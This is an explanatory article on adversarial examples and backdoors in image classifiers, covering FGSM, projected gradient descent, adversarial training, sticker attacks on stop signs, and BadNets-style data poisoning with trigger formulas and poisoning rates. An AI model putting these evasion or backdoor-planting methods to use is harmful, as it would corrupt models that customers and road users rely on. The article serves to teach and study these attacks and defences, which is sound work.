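# Adversarial Examples, Adversarial Training and Their Limits Against Backdoors

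## What is an adversarial example, and what is a backdoor?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a trained machine-learning model gets it wrong. Typically, an attacker changes the pixel values of a photograph by amounts a person would hardly notice, and a classifier that labelled the original correctly now gives a different label, often with high confidence. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model during training. The model works normally unless an input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger, in which case it gives the answer the attacker picked in advance.

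Work on adversarial examples in deep networks goes back to 2013, and the first backdoor attacks on image classifiers date from 2017. The best-known defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, in which developers generate such examples against a model as it learns and train it on them. A backdoor's trigger is also a change to the input, so it was natural to hope that the same defence would stop backdoors. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) wrote that this belief was widely held but that few earlier studies had made the defence work against backdoors.

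### Scores, loss and two gradients

An image classifier is a function from pixel values to class scores. Each colour photograph in the widely used CIFAR-10 dataset is 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour channels, so it is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The classifier computes ten scores from that list, one per class, using weights that are learned during training and often number in the millions. Its last step converts the scores into probabilities, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label.

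Training uses a measure of error called the loss. The common choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. For an image of a stop sign, the loss is about 0.1 if the model gives "stop sign" a probability of 90%, and about 2.3 if it gives 10%. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is how much the loss would rise or fall with a small change in each weight. It then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

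An attacker can run this procedure in reverse. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) set out the training and attack problems together in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes. Training adjusts the weights θ to minimise loss(θ, x, y) over images x with correct labels y. The attacker holds θ fixed and looks for a permitted change δ to one image that maximises loss(θ, x + δ, y).

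A toy model shows how the two gradients differ. Take two pixels and a single score, s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with weights (2, −1) and pixel values (0.5, 0.3). The gradient of s with respect to the weights is the image, (0.5, 0.3), and the gradient with respect to the image is the weights, (2, −1). An attacker who cannot change the weights can therefore raise the score by brightening the first pixel and darkening the second. A deep network has many layers, but backpropagation, which computes the weight gradients for training, can compute the input gradient too. Projected gradient descent, the standard attack, repeats small steps of this kind.

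### How large is a small change?

Permitted changes are usually limited by a norm, a rule that gives the size of a change as one number. Suppose an attacker changes three pixel values by 0.03, −0.04 and 0. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest single change, here 0.04. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, √(0.03² + 0.04² + 0²) = 0.05. The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm the attacker's change may have.

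Much of the CIFAR-10 literature sets ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Image files normally store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so 8/255 (about 0.031) is eight steps on the original scale. A red value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. For comparison, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) pointed out that an 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to changes smaller than that.

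The limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker may change all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image at once. If every value shifts by the full 8/255, the change has an ℓ2 size of about 1.74. Turning one black pixel white has an ℓ2 size of about 1.73, but its ℓ∞ size is 1, about 32 times the limit. Whether a slight change to the whole image and a large change to one pixel count as similar attacks therefore depends on the norm.

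Neither norm captures what people mean by "looks the same". Rotating a photograph by a few degrees can change it hugely by both measures, though it looks nearly the same to a viewer. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), the paper behind modern adversarial training, used the ℓ∞ limit and called for richer notions of perceptual similarity in future work.

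### Threat models

A claim that a model is robust means little without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the standard reference for classifying attackers by what they know. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published this taxonomy in March 2025 as AI 100-2e2025. It defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system. For adversarial examples, the important part is access to the weights, which lets the attacker compute gradients. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most send inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attacks lie in between, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. An attacker without access can also train a substitute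 model, build adversarial examples on it, and try them on the real target, which is called a transfer attack. White-box access is a strong assumption, and researchers make it mainly to test a system against the worst case.

Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong label, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign.

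Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images it still classifies correctly when a specified attack alters each one within a specified budget. If a model classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, and the attack then succeeds on 40 of those 90, clean accuracy is 90% and robust accuracy is 50%. A stronger attack might succeed on 60, which would lower the same model's robust accuracy to 30%.

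### One stop sign, two attacks

Researchers have demonstrated both attacks on road signs. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) trained an ordinary classifier on the 17 most common signs in a US dataset. It reached 91% accuracy, and they left its weights unchanged during the attack. With white-box access, they searched for a perturbation that would make the model classify a stop sign as "Speed Limit 45". To make the perturbation work from many distances and angles, they optimised it over a range of photographs of the sign and over artificial changes in cropping and brightness. They used a mask to confine it to a few patches on the sign and added a term to the objective that discouraged colours a printer cannot reproduce. They printed the result as black and white stickers and put them on a real stop sign.

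The classifier read the sign as Speed Limit 45 from all 15 positions in the stationary test, with confidence ranging from 37% to 79%. In video from a phone on a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour, the attack succeeded in 84.8% of the sampled frames, while the classifier read the clean sign correctly in every frame. Another sticker design, which imitated graffiti, had a 66.7% success rate in the stationary test. This threat model is looser than an ε of 8/255 because it allows visible stickers, but it restricts where they go and what they resemble. The attack is also a little unusual in using one perturbation for many photographs, since in the common digital setting the attacker computes a new change for each image.

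These figures come from a classifier that the researchers built. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) describes the first large-scale test of such attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems. Some attacks worked every time against particular functions of particular systems, but they did not generalise, and overall success was much lower than the academic results suggested. This is probably because many commercial systems have a form of spatial memory for signs, which tests on single images leave out.

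*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes an attack made during training. The attacker is the company that trains the model. The customer specifies the architecture, gets back the weights, and accepts them if accuracy on a private set of test images is high enough. The attacker copies training photographs of stop signs, pastes a yellow square the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of each sign, changes the label to "speed limit", and trains the model on the original training set plus these altered copies.

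The customer's check would have found almost nothing wrong. Average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for an honestly trained network. Accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, but a gain on warning signs offset most of that drop in the average. With the yellow square in place, the network classified 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

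Covering part of a sign with the yellow square slightly reduced accuracy even for the network without a backdoor, from an average of 90.0% to 82.0%. Accuracy fell to 1.3% for a second backdoored network, which Gu and colleagues had trained to give a random wrong label whenever the square appeared.

Both attackers end up with a stop sign that has something stuck to it. The difference lies in what they did before, and when:

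| Stage | Test-time attack | Backdoor attack |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The attacker plays no part | The attacker chooses a trigger and a target label |
| Training | The developer trains an honest model | The attacker poisons the data, or controls the training itself |
| Acceptance test | The model shows its ordinary accuracy | The model shows close to ordinary accuracy |
| Use | The attacker computes a change that fools this model | The attacker adds the trigger, with nothing left to compute |

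Gu and colleagues contrasted backdoors with the sticker attack. Stickers used against a network without a backdoor must have whatever pattern the calculation yields, but a backdoor attacker is free to choose a pattern that draws less attention.

A backdoor can also reach people who train part of the model themselves. In a further experiment, the user downloaded the backdoored US network and retrained its final layers on clean photographs of Swedish signs. The backdoor weakened but survived. The retrained network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, and 61.6% of those with the yellow square. For a network that started from the honest version, the figures were 72.7% and 70.2%.

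### Poisoning the training data

Planting triggers in training examples is a form of data poisoning. Gao and colleagues write the basic operation as x̃ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t, where x is the clean image, t is the trigger pattern, m is a mask that is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 everywhere else, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The formula replaces the pixels under the mask and keeps the others. Some triggers cover the whole image instead. A blended trigger mixes a second image t into the first, x̃ = (1 − α)x + αt, with α kept small so that the trigger is hard to see.

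The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that carries the trigger, and it can be low. In Gu and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, where the trigger could be a single bright pixel in the corner, the attack succeeded at a poisoning rate of 10%. In their main experiments on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, Gao and colleagues used 0.5% (250 images) for patch triggers and 5% for whole-image triggers.

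In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger and also changes the label, as with the stop signs above. Anyone who looks through the data can spot a stop sign labelled "speed limit". Clean-label poisoning avoids this. The attacker puts yellow squares only on real speed-limit signs, whose labels stay correct, and later sticks a yellow square on a stop sign. This attack is harder to carry out because a speed-limit sign already has every feature the network needs, so the square adds little. The label-consistent attack, which Gao and colleagues included in their tests, addresses this by also adding an adversarial perturbation to each poisoned image. The perturbation makes the ordinary features less useful, so the network relies more on the trigger. According to Vassilev and colleagues, clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples but make the more realistic assumption that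 the attacker doesn't control the labels. With malware classifiers, for example, an attacker can submit files to a shared database, but antivirus software assigns the labels.

Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. For the yellow square, it was 90.3%. Papers on test-time attacks define the term differently. Eykholt and colleagues, for example, counted only images that the classifier had labelled correctly before the stickers were added.

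### Where the two attacks sit in NIST's taxonomy

NIST classifies attacks on predictive models, which include image classifiers, first by the stage at which they happen. Poisoning happens during training, and evasion, NIST's term for the test-time attack, happens during deployment. NIST then classifies attacks by whether the attacker wants to make a system unavailable, make it give wrong outputs, or extract private information. Adversarial examples and backdoors both belong to the second group, which NIST calls integrity violations. Evasion is listed as NISTAML.022, black-box evasion as NISTAML.025, backdoor poisoning as NISTAML.023, and the clean-label backdoor as NISTAML.021.

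Adversarial examples and backdoors also differ in what the attacker must control. NIST lists six attacker capabilities: control of training data, the model, test inputs, and source code; the ability to query the model; and a "label limit", meaning the attacker cannot change training labels. White-box evasion requires control of test inputs. Vassilev and colleagues call backdoors the only attack in the literature that requires control of both test inputs and training data. An attacker who controls the training code can also plant a backdoor, particularly when the customer has outsourced training. The BadNets attacker had that kind of control and could even have set the weights by hand.

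## How were adversarial examples discovered?

Researchers were altering inputs to fool trained classifiers about a decade before anyone did it to a deep network. The first targets were spam filters. A common kind, naive Bayes, learns one number for each word, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate email. The filter adds up the numbers for a message's words and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. A spammer can lower the total without changing the sales pitch by adding words that are more common in legitimate email.

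*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer who knows the filter's parameters. The data came from a linguistics mailing list and included 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. The filter missed 94 spam messages when the spammer left them unaltered, and all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words to each. Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that assumed the spammer would add words in this way, and it missed 93.

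Real spammers rarely know the filter's parameters. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, described two attacks first presented at a spam conference at MIT in 2004. Adding random words got only 0.04% of the messages through. Sending 10,000 messages to one user and tracking which ones arrived revealed a small set of words that got spam past the filter. In 2005, Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, found that a spammer with no feedback could get half of the blocked spam through by adding 150 well-chosen words or fewer. A spammer who could send test queries to the filter needed only 30 words.

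### Gradients against malware detectors

A naive Bayes filter is linear, meaning its score is a weighted sum of its inputs. Some researchers hoped nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) quote a 2013 study whose most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector. They think the detector looked robust only because the attack was too simple.

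*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013; posted online in 2017) introduced a stronger attack. It works on any classifier whose score g(x) has a gradient. If a positive score means "malicious", the attacker starts from a malicious file x₀ and tries to minimise g(x) while keeping the distance d(x, x₀) at or below a limit d_max. The attacker repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers g, moving the point back to the edge of the allowed region if it goes past the limit, until g stops falling. Projected gradient descent uses the same loop.

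The researchers described each PDF by how often certain keywords occurred in it. They only allowed the counts to increase, because adding a keyword is easy but removing one can break the file. With 5 to 10 additions, malicious files almost always evaded a linear support vector machine, a standard type of classifier. Neural networks seemed much more robust, largely because their gradients were close to zero in many places, which stalled the search for changes that would evade detection. Adding a term that pulled the file towards known legitimate files restarted the search, and more files evaded detection. Attackers who could query the detector but not inspect it did nearly as well by training a substitute on just 100 files labelled with the detector's outputs.

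Biggio and colleagues also altered a handwritten 3 from MNIST, a standard dataset of 28 by 28 pixel greyscale digits, until a classifier labelled it a 7. The altered image still looked only slightly like a 7. Biggio and Roli later called this work the first to produce adversarial examples on MNIST against nonlinear learning algorithms, but the published digit demonstration used a linear classifier, and the nonlinear classifiers attacked in the work were PDF detectors.

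Biggio and colleagues attributed the vulnerability to parts of the input space that contain few or no training examples. Training does little to constrain the score there, so a classifier may label such a region "legitimate" without evidence. Their suggested remedies included adding the attack samples to the training set.

### The smallest change that fools a deep network

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) wanted to see what deep networks had learned, according to Biggio and Roli, and looked for the smallest change to an image that would change its label. They were not studying security. They expected the background or the shape of the object to change, but the changes were almost invisible. The paper called the altered images "adversarial examples", a term that Goodfellow (2018), a co-author, recalls coining during the writing.

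They set the search up as an optimisation problem. Given an image x with m pixel values, a classifier f and a chosen label l, find the perturbation r that solves:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

The first condition says that the classifier must give the altered image the chosen label. The second keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1, so that the result is still a valid image. Solving this exactly is hard for a neural network, because the condition on the label gives an optimiser no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalty:

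minimise c|r| + loss_f(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

The loss is measured against the label the attacker wants, so lowering it pushes the classifier towards that wrong label. The constant c sets how heavily the size of the perturbation r is penalised. If c is too large, r stays tiny and the label doesn't change, and if c is too small, r is larger than it needs to be. The researchers solved the problem for different values of c, looking for the smallest perturbation that still worked. They used box-constrained L-BFGS, an optimisation method that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients and keeps each variable within fixed bounds. The result is an approximation, and a smaller perturbation may exist, because the method would find the true minimum if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped), but a neural network's loss isn't.

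Their best-known images fooled AlexNet, a 2012 network that classifies photographs from the large ImageNet dataset. They randomly picked photographs that AlexNet classified correctly and altered each one until the network classified it as an ostrich. The altered photographs look the same as the originals to a viewer. Over 64 examples, the average distortion, measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel value, was 0.0065, or about 1.7 steps on the 0-to-255 scale of an image file. They found a close adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network they studied.

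On MNIST, an average distortion of 0.058 was enough to reduce a network's accuracy on its training images to 0%. The network had two hidden layers of 100 units and a test error of 1.64%. A linear classifier required a similar distortion, 0.062, so depth was unlikely to be the whole problem. Extremely strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised the linear classifier's figure to 0.14 but also raised its test error from 7.4% to 20%.

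Random noise was far less harmful. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to 0%. The direction of a perturbation therefore matters much more than its size, and someone who tests a classifier with random noise can easily miss the problem.

### Transfer between models

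Szegedy and colleagues tested whether such finely tuned perturbations depend on the chance details of a single training run by giving the examples made on each MNIST model to the other models. The table shows the error rates for five of their six models. The autoencoder model is a classifier on top of features that a network learned by reconstructing its own input.

| Examples made on (average distortion) | Linear, light weight decay | Linear, extreme weight decay | Network, 2 × 100 units | Network, 2 × 200 units | Autoencoder model |
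|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered training images | 6.7% | 21.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.57% |
| Linear, light weight decay (0.062) | 100% | 22.7% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Linear, extreme weight decay (0.14) | 71.9% | 100% | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% |
| Network, 2 × 100 units (0.058) | 28.9% | 21.1% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
| Network, 2 × 200 units (0.065) | 38.2% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Autoencoder model (0.086) | 23.4% | 24.8% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
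| Gaussian noise (0.1) | 5.0% | 18.3% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |

Adversarial examples transferred between models, but at very uneven rates. Those made on the 200-unit network fooled the 100-unit network 20.3% of the time, although that network made no errors on the unaltered images or on images with larger random noise. In the other direction, the rate was only 6.6%. The linear model with extreme weight decay misclassified 21% to 25% of the examples made on other models, but this shows almost no transfer, because it also misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered images. Examples made on that linear model fooled the others most often, but they also had about twice the distortion.

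The models in the table all learned from the same images. To test whether transfer depended on this, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained networks A and B, which had different layer sizes, on one half, and network C, which had the same layer sizes as A, on the other. All three had a test error of about 2%. Adversarial versions of the test images made using A fooled B 26.2% of the time and C 5.9% of the time, while random noise of similar size gave error rates of 2.2% to 2.6%. When the researchers enlarged each perturbation from about 0.06 to 0.1 without changing its direction, the rates rose to 98% for B and 43% for C. Random noise of size 0.1 still gave error rates below 3%. An attacker who has neither the model nor its training data can therefore partly compensate by using a larger perturbation.

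### Pockets in the input space

Szegedy and colleagues also tried training on adversarial examples. They mixed a pool of them into the MNIST training set and continually replaced part of the pool with new ones. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units reached a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight decay alone and about 1.3% for dropout, a method that randomly switches off units during training. Accuracy improved only when they also perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers and trained the layers above on the results. They reported better accuracy on ordinary images but gave no figure for how well the network resisted new attacks. The method was slow because each adversarial example required its own L-BFGS search.

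In "Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013), Christian Szegedy and his colleagues were puzzled that a network could do so well on new images and still fail on near-copies of them. They tentatively suggested that adversarial examples sit in "pockets" of the input space that are extremely improbable, and so almost never turn up in a test set, but are close to virtually every image. They compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers, because a randomly chosen point on the number line is almost never rational but always has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. They wrote that they did not have a deep understanding of how often adversarial examples occur.

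Szegedy and colleagues also calculated an upper bound on how much each layer of AlexNet could amplify a change to its input. The bound was 2.75 for the first layer and between 3 and 11 for each of the other seven. Multiplying all eight gives a bound of about 790,000 for the whole network. A small enough bound would rule out adversarial examples, but a large one doesn't prove that any exist, because real perturbations may never come near it. They suggested penalising large bounds during training.

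### Many tiny changes add up

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that pockets weren't needed to explain adversarial examples, and that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Two of the three researchers, Goodfellow and Szegedy, had also worked on the 2013 paper.

Their argument starts with a linear model, which computes a score w · x from weights w and an input x. Adding a perturbation η changes the score by w · η. If no input value may change by more than ε, the attacker raises the score most by moving each value by the full ε, up if its weight is positive and down if its weight is negative. With n input values and weights of average size m, the score then rises by εmn. This increase grows with n, while the perturbation's ℓ∞ size stays at ε.

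Suppose ε is 0.01 and the average weight has size 0.1. With 10 inputs, the attacker can shift the score by 0.01 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.01. With the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, the shift is 3.07. If the score is the log-odds of the correct class and starts at 2, the model gives that class a probability of 88%. A shift of 0.01 against it leaves the probability at 88%, while a shift of 3.07 cuts it to about 25%. (This holds the average weight fixed. If weights shrank in proportion to the number of inputs, the shift wouldn't grow.)

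The same arithmetic explains why random noise does so little. If each input moves up or down by ε at random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. With 3,072 inputs and every weight of size 0.1, the typical shift is about 0.06, or 1/55 of the adversarial shift.

Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers deliberately make deep networks behave in nearly linear ways because this makes them easier to train. The popular ReLU unit, for instance, outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged. The perturbation that works best against a linear model should therefore also harm a deep network's accuracy.

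### The fast gradient sign method

This reasoning leads directly to an attack. Close to an image x, the loss J behaves roughly like a linear function whose weights are its gradient with respect to the pixels. The best perturbation within an ℓ∞ limit of ε is then:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

As before, θ is the weights and y the correct label. The sign function turns each component of the gradient into +1, −1 or 0. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). In the earlier toy model with weights (2, −1), an attacker with ε = 0.1 can raise the score by 0.3 by adding 0.1 to the first pixel and subtracting 0.1 from the second. The first pixel has twice the effect on the score, but both change by the same amount because the ℓ∞ limit applies to each pixel separately, so the attacker gains most by changing each by the full ε. FGSM needs only one gradient calculation,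 whereas the L-BFGS search needs many. It finds the worst perturbation exactly for a linear classifier with two classes, but only approximates it for a deep network.

Their demonstration used a photograph of a panda and GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. They set ε to 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts the pixel values. GoogLeNet classified the original image as "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered image as "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks*, which reprints the figure.

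On MNIST, the researchers used a much larger ε of 0.25, on the grounds that each pixel is essentially either ink or no ink and that people can still read the altered digits. A linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered test images. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. The researchers took the success of such a crude attack as evidence for their explanation.

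Goodfellow and colleagues had more direct evidence against the pockets. When they moved an image steadily further along the FGSM direction, the network's class scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong label held over a wide range of ε. This also suggested why adversarial examples transfer. If only the general direction matters, and different models learn similar weights for the same task, one perturbation can fool many of them. They tested this by giving a linear classifier adversarial examples made on a maxout network. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, which responds only to inputs near a learned centre and is far from linear, matched the maxout network's wrong class 54.3% of the time when both were wrong. The researchers acknowledged that their hypothesis did not explain every shared mistake, and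 others later proposed different causes, including some in the data rather than the model.

They also ruled out two simpler remedies. Averaging the predictions of twelve maxout networks still gave an error rate of 91.1% when the attack targeted the whole group. A classifier that also modelled the images themselves, which might have helped it recognise unnatural inputs, had an error rate of 97.5%.

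### The first adversarial training with FGSM

Because FGSM was so cheap, Goodfellow and colleagues could generate new adversarial examples throughout training, always against the current version of the model. They minimised a mixture of two losses:

αJ(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)J(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y)

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image, and the second is the loss on its FGSM version with the correct label. They set α to 0.5, which weights the terms equally, and didn't try other values.

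Adversarial training lowered the maxout network's clean test error on MNIST from 0.94% to 0.84%. The researchers then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and used its error on adversarial validation images to decide when to stop training. The clean test error averaged 0.782% over five runs. Without adversarial training, the enlarged network overfitted slightly and had an error of 1.14%.

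Adversarial training cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size did almost nothing, leaving the error at 86.2% or 90.4% depending on the type of noise. Examples made on the original network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, and examples made on the trained network fooled the original 40.9% of the time. When the trained network did misclassify an adversarial example, its average confidence was still 81.4%. All of these tests used the same one-step attack as the training, and later researchers found that networks trained this way can fail against attacks that take several steps.

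## How does projected gradient descent find an adversarial example?

FGSM takes a single full-sized step, which works best when the loss is close to linear across the allowed region. A deep network's loss usually curves over that distance, so a direction that raises the loss at first may lower it farther out. Projected gradient descent (PGD) instead takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

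Both attacks try to solve the same problem, which Mądry and colleagues write as:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S

Here L is the loss, S is the set of allowed perturbations, and θ, x and y are as before. With an ℓ∞ limit, the allowed images form a box around the original, called the ε-ball. For a CIFAR-10 image, this box has 3,072 dimensions. No formula gives the point in the box with the highest loss, and the loss may have many separate peaks, so the attacker has to search.

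### The algorithm

The PGD update is:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

The part inside the outer brackets is an FGSM step of size α, and Π is the projection that returns the result to the ε-ball. The full attack runs as follows:

1. Pick a random point in the ε-ball around the original image, and clip it to valid pixel values.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at the current point.
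3. Add α to each pixel value whose gradient is positive, and subtract α from each one whose gradient is negative.
4. Project: if a value is now more than ε from its original, move it back to the limit.
5. Clip values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.
6. Save the image if its loss is the highest so far.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 a fixed number of times.
8. Restart from new random points as often as computing time allows, and return the saved image.

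Suppose a red value is 120 on the 0-to-255 scale, with ε = 8 and α = 2. Four upward steps take it to 128. A fifth would take it to 130, and projection puts it back at 128. If the original value were 250, the budget would allow 258, but clipping stops it at 255. With an ℓ2 limit, projection applies to the whole perturbation δ. If δ is longer than ε, the attacker multiplies it by ε/‖δ‖₂.

Mądry and colleagues chose signed steps because they make the step size simpler to set. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, they used 40 steps of 0.01. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, they used steps of 2/255, taking 7 during training and 20 in their hardest test. In each case the steps add up to more than ε, so a search that starts at the original image can reach the edge of the box and still have steps left to change direction.

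The random start helps because the gradient at the original image can be a poor guide to the rest of the box. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 95.2% clean accuracy, FGSM reduced accuracy to 32.7%. Adding a small random shift before FGSM's single step reduced it to 25.1%, and 20 steps of PGD reduced it to 3.5%. Restarts matter more on networks that are harder to fool. An MNIST network trained to resist PGD classified 93.2% of images correctly after 40 steps from one start, 90.4% after 40 steps from each of 20 starts, and 89.3% when each of the 20 starts ran for 100 steps. The last attack needs 2,000 gradient calculations per image, compared with one for FGSM.

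Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard method for minimising a function within limits, but the attack named after it increases the loss. Mądry and colleagues describe the attack as PGD on the negative loss, since decreasing −L is the same as increasing L. The name fits a targeted attack without this adjustment, because the attacker lowers the loss measured against the chosen wrong label.

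### A worked example

Suppose the attacker can change only one pixel value, by an amount δ of at most 0.3 in either direction. Let the wrong class's lead over the correct class be:

g(δ) = 0.5 − 100(δ − 0.1)²

An attack succeeds wherever g is positive. On the original image, g(0) = −0.5, so the model classifies it correctly. The slope of g is −200(δ − 0.1), which is +20 at δ = 0, so both attacks start by increasing δ.

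FGSM jumps the full distance to δ = 0.3, where g = 0.5 − 100 × 0.2² = −3.5. The attack fails, and the correct class is further ahead than before. PGD with steps of 0.05, started at δ = 0 for simplicity, first reaches δ = 0.05, where g = 0.5 − 100 × 0.05² = 0.25 and the model is wrong. The slope is still positive, so the next step goes to the peak at δ = 0.1, where g = 0.5 and the slope is zero.

The adversarial examples all lie between about δ = 0.03 and δ = 0.17, and the search can miss them if the step size is badly chosen. With steps of 0.2, the search goes from 0 to 0.2, where g is again −0.5 and the slope points back. It then alternates between those two points forever. With steps of 0.001, twenty steps reach only δ = 0.02, where g is still −0.14. In both cases the search finds no adversarial example, so the model would wrongly appear robust.

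### Many peaks of similar height

A real loss surface has many peaks, and a search that follows the gradient could easily stop at a low one. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five examples from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 evaluation sets, and continuing each run until the loss levelled off. They did this for ordinary networks and for networks trained to resist PGD.

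The runs ended at many different peaks in the loss. The peaks were about as far apart as randomly chosen points in the box, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90°, so these were substantially different solutions. The loss dipped along the straight line between two peaks but stayed well above the loss at a random point. Some successful perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image, so an attack that takes a single step from that image would never find them.

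Yet the final loss values for each image were tightly grouped, with no extreme outliers. A run's starting point affected which peak it found but had little effect on the peak's height. The peaks were much lower for networks trained to resist PGD.

### Does PGD stand for all gradient-based attacks?

Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that first-order attacks, which use only the first derivatives (gradients) of the loss with respect to the input, will not find significantly better maxima than PGD. If the conjecture holds, a network that resists PGD resists all first-order attacks. They compared this to cryptography, where a system only has to withstand attackers with limited computing power.

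"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" acknowledges that isolated, much higher peaks in the loss might exist. If each random start had a 1 in 100,000 chance of reaching such a peak, 100,000 starts would still have about a 37% chance of missing it. The paper argues that other first-order attacks would also struggle to find these peaks.

A more practical weakness is that the experiment measured cross-entropy, while an attacker wants a wrong label. With more than two classes, the perturbation with the higher loss is not always the one that changes the label. Suppose one perturbation leaves the correct class with a probability of 34% and spreads the rest evenly over nine other classes, at about 7% each. The label is still correct, although the loss is 1.08. Another perturbation leaves the correct class at 45% and raises one wrong class to 50%, which makes the label wrong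 with a loss of only 0.80. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would select the first perturbation.

*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) exploited this gap by running PGD with other losses that target each wrong class in turn. This lowered the PGD-trained MNIST network's accuracy to 88.36%, from 89.3% in the original tests, and the CIFAR-10 network's to 44.03%, from 45.8%. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that no single loss is reliable. A margin loss, the difference between the correct class's score and the highest wrong score, did best on average but sometimes did worse than cross-entropy. Switching from cross-entropy to a margin loss within a run lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.05 points on average, and a rescaled margin loss lowered it by 1.39.

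These gains are small, so the conjecture was a good approximation for the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained. But it isn't guaranteed to hold, and PGD with one loss gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

The conjecture also leaves out attacks that need no gradients from the target. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, divide these into score-based attacks, which use the model's output scores; decision-based attacks, which use only its labels; and transfer attacks. Such attacks matter most when a defence makes the gradient useless but does not remove the adversarial examples. PGD then stalls, as the early gradient attacks on PDF malware detectors did, but an attack that uses only the model's outputs may still succeed.

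### Two related attacks

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced PGD's closest predecessor, the "basic iterative method", a year before PGD. It repeats FGSM with steps of one pixel level and clips the result to the ε-ball after each step. The method has the same objective and constraint as PGD but starts at the original image. The paper set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8.

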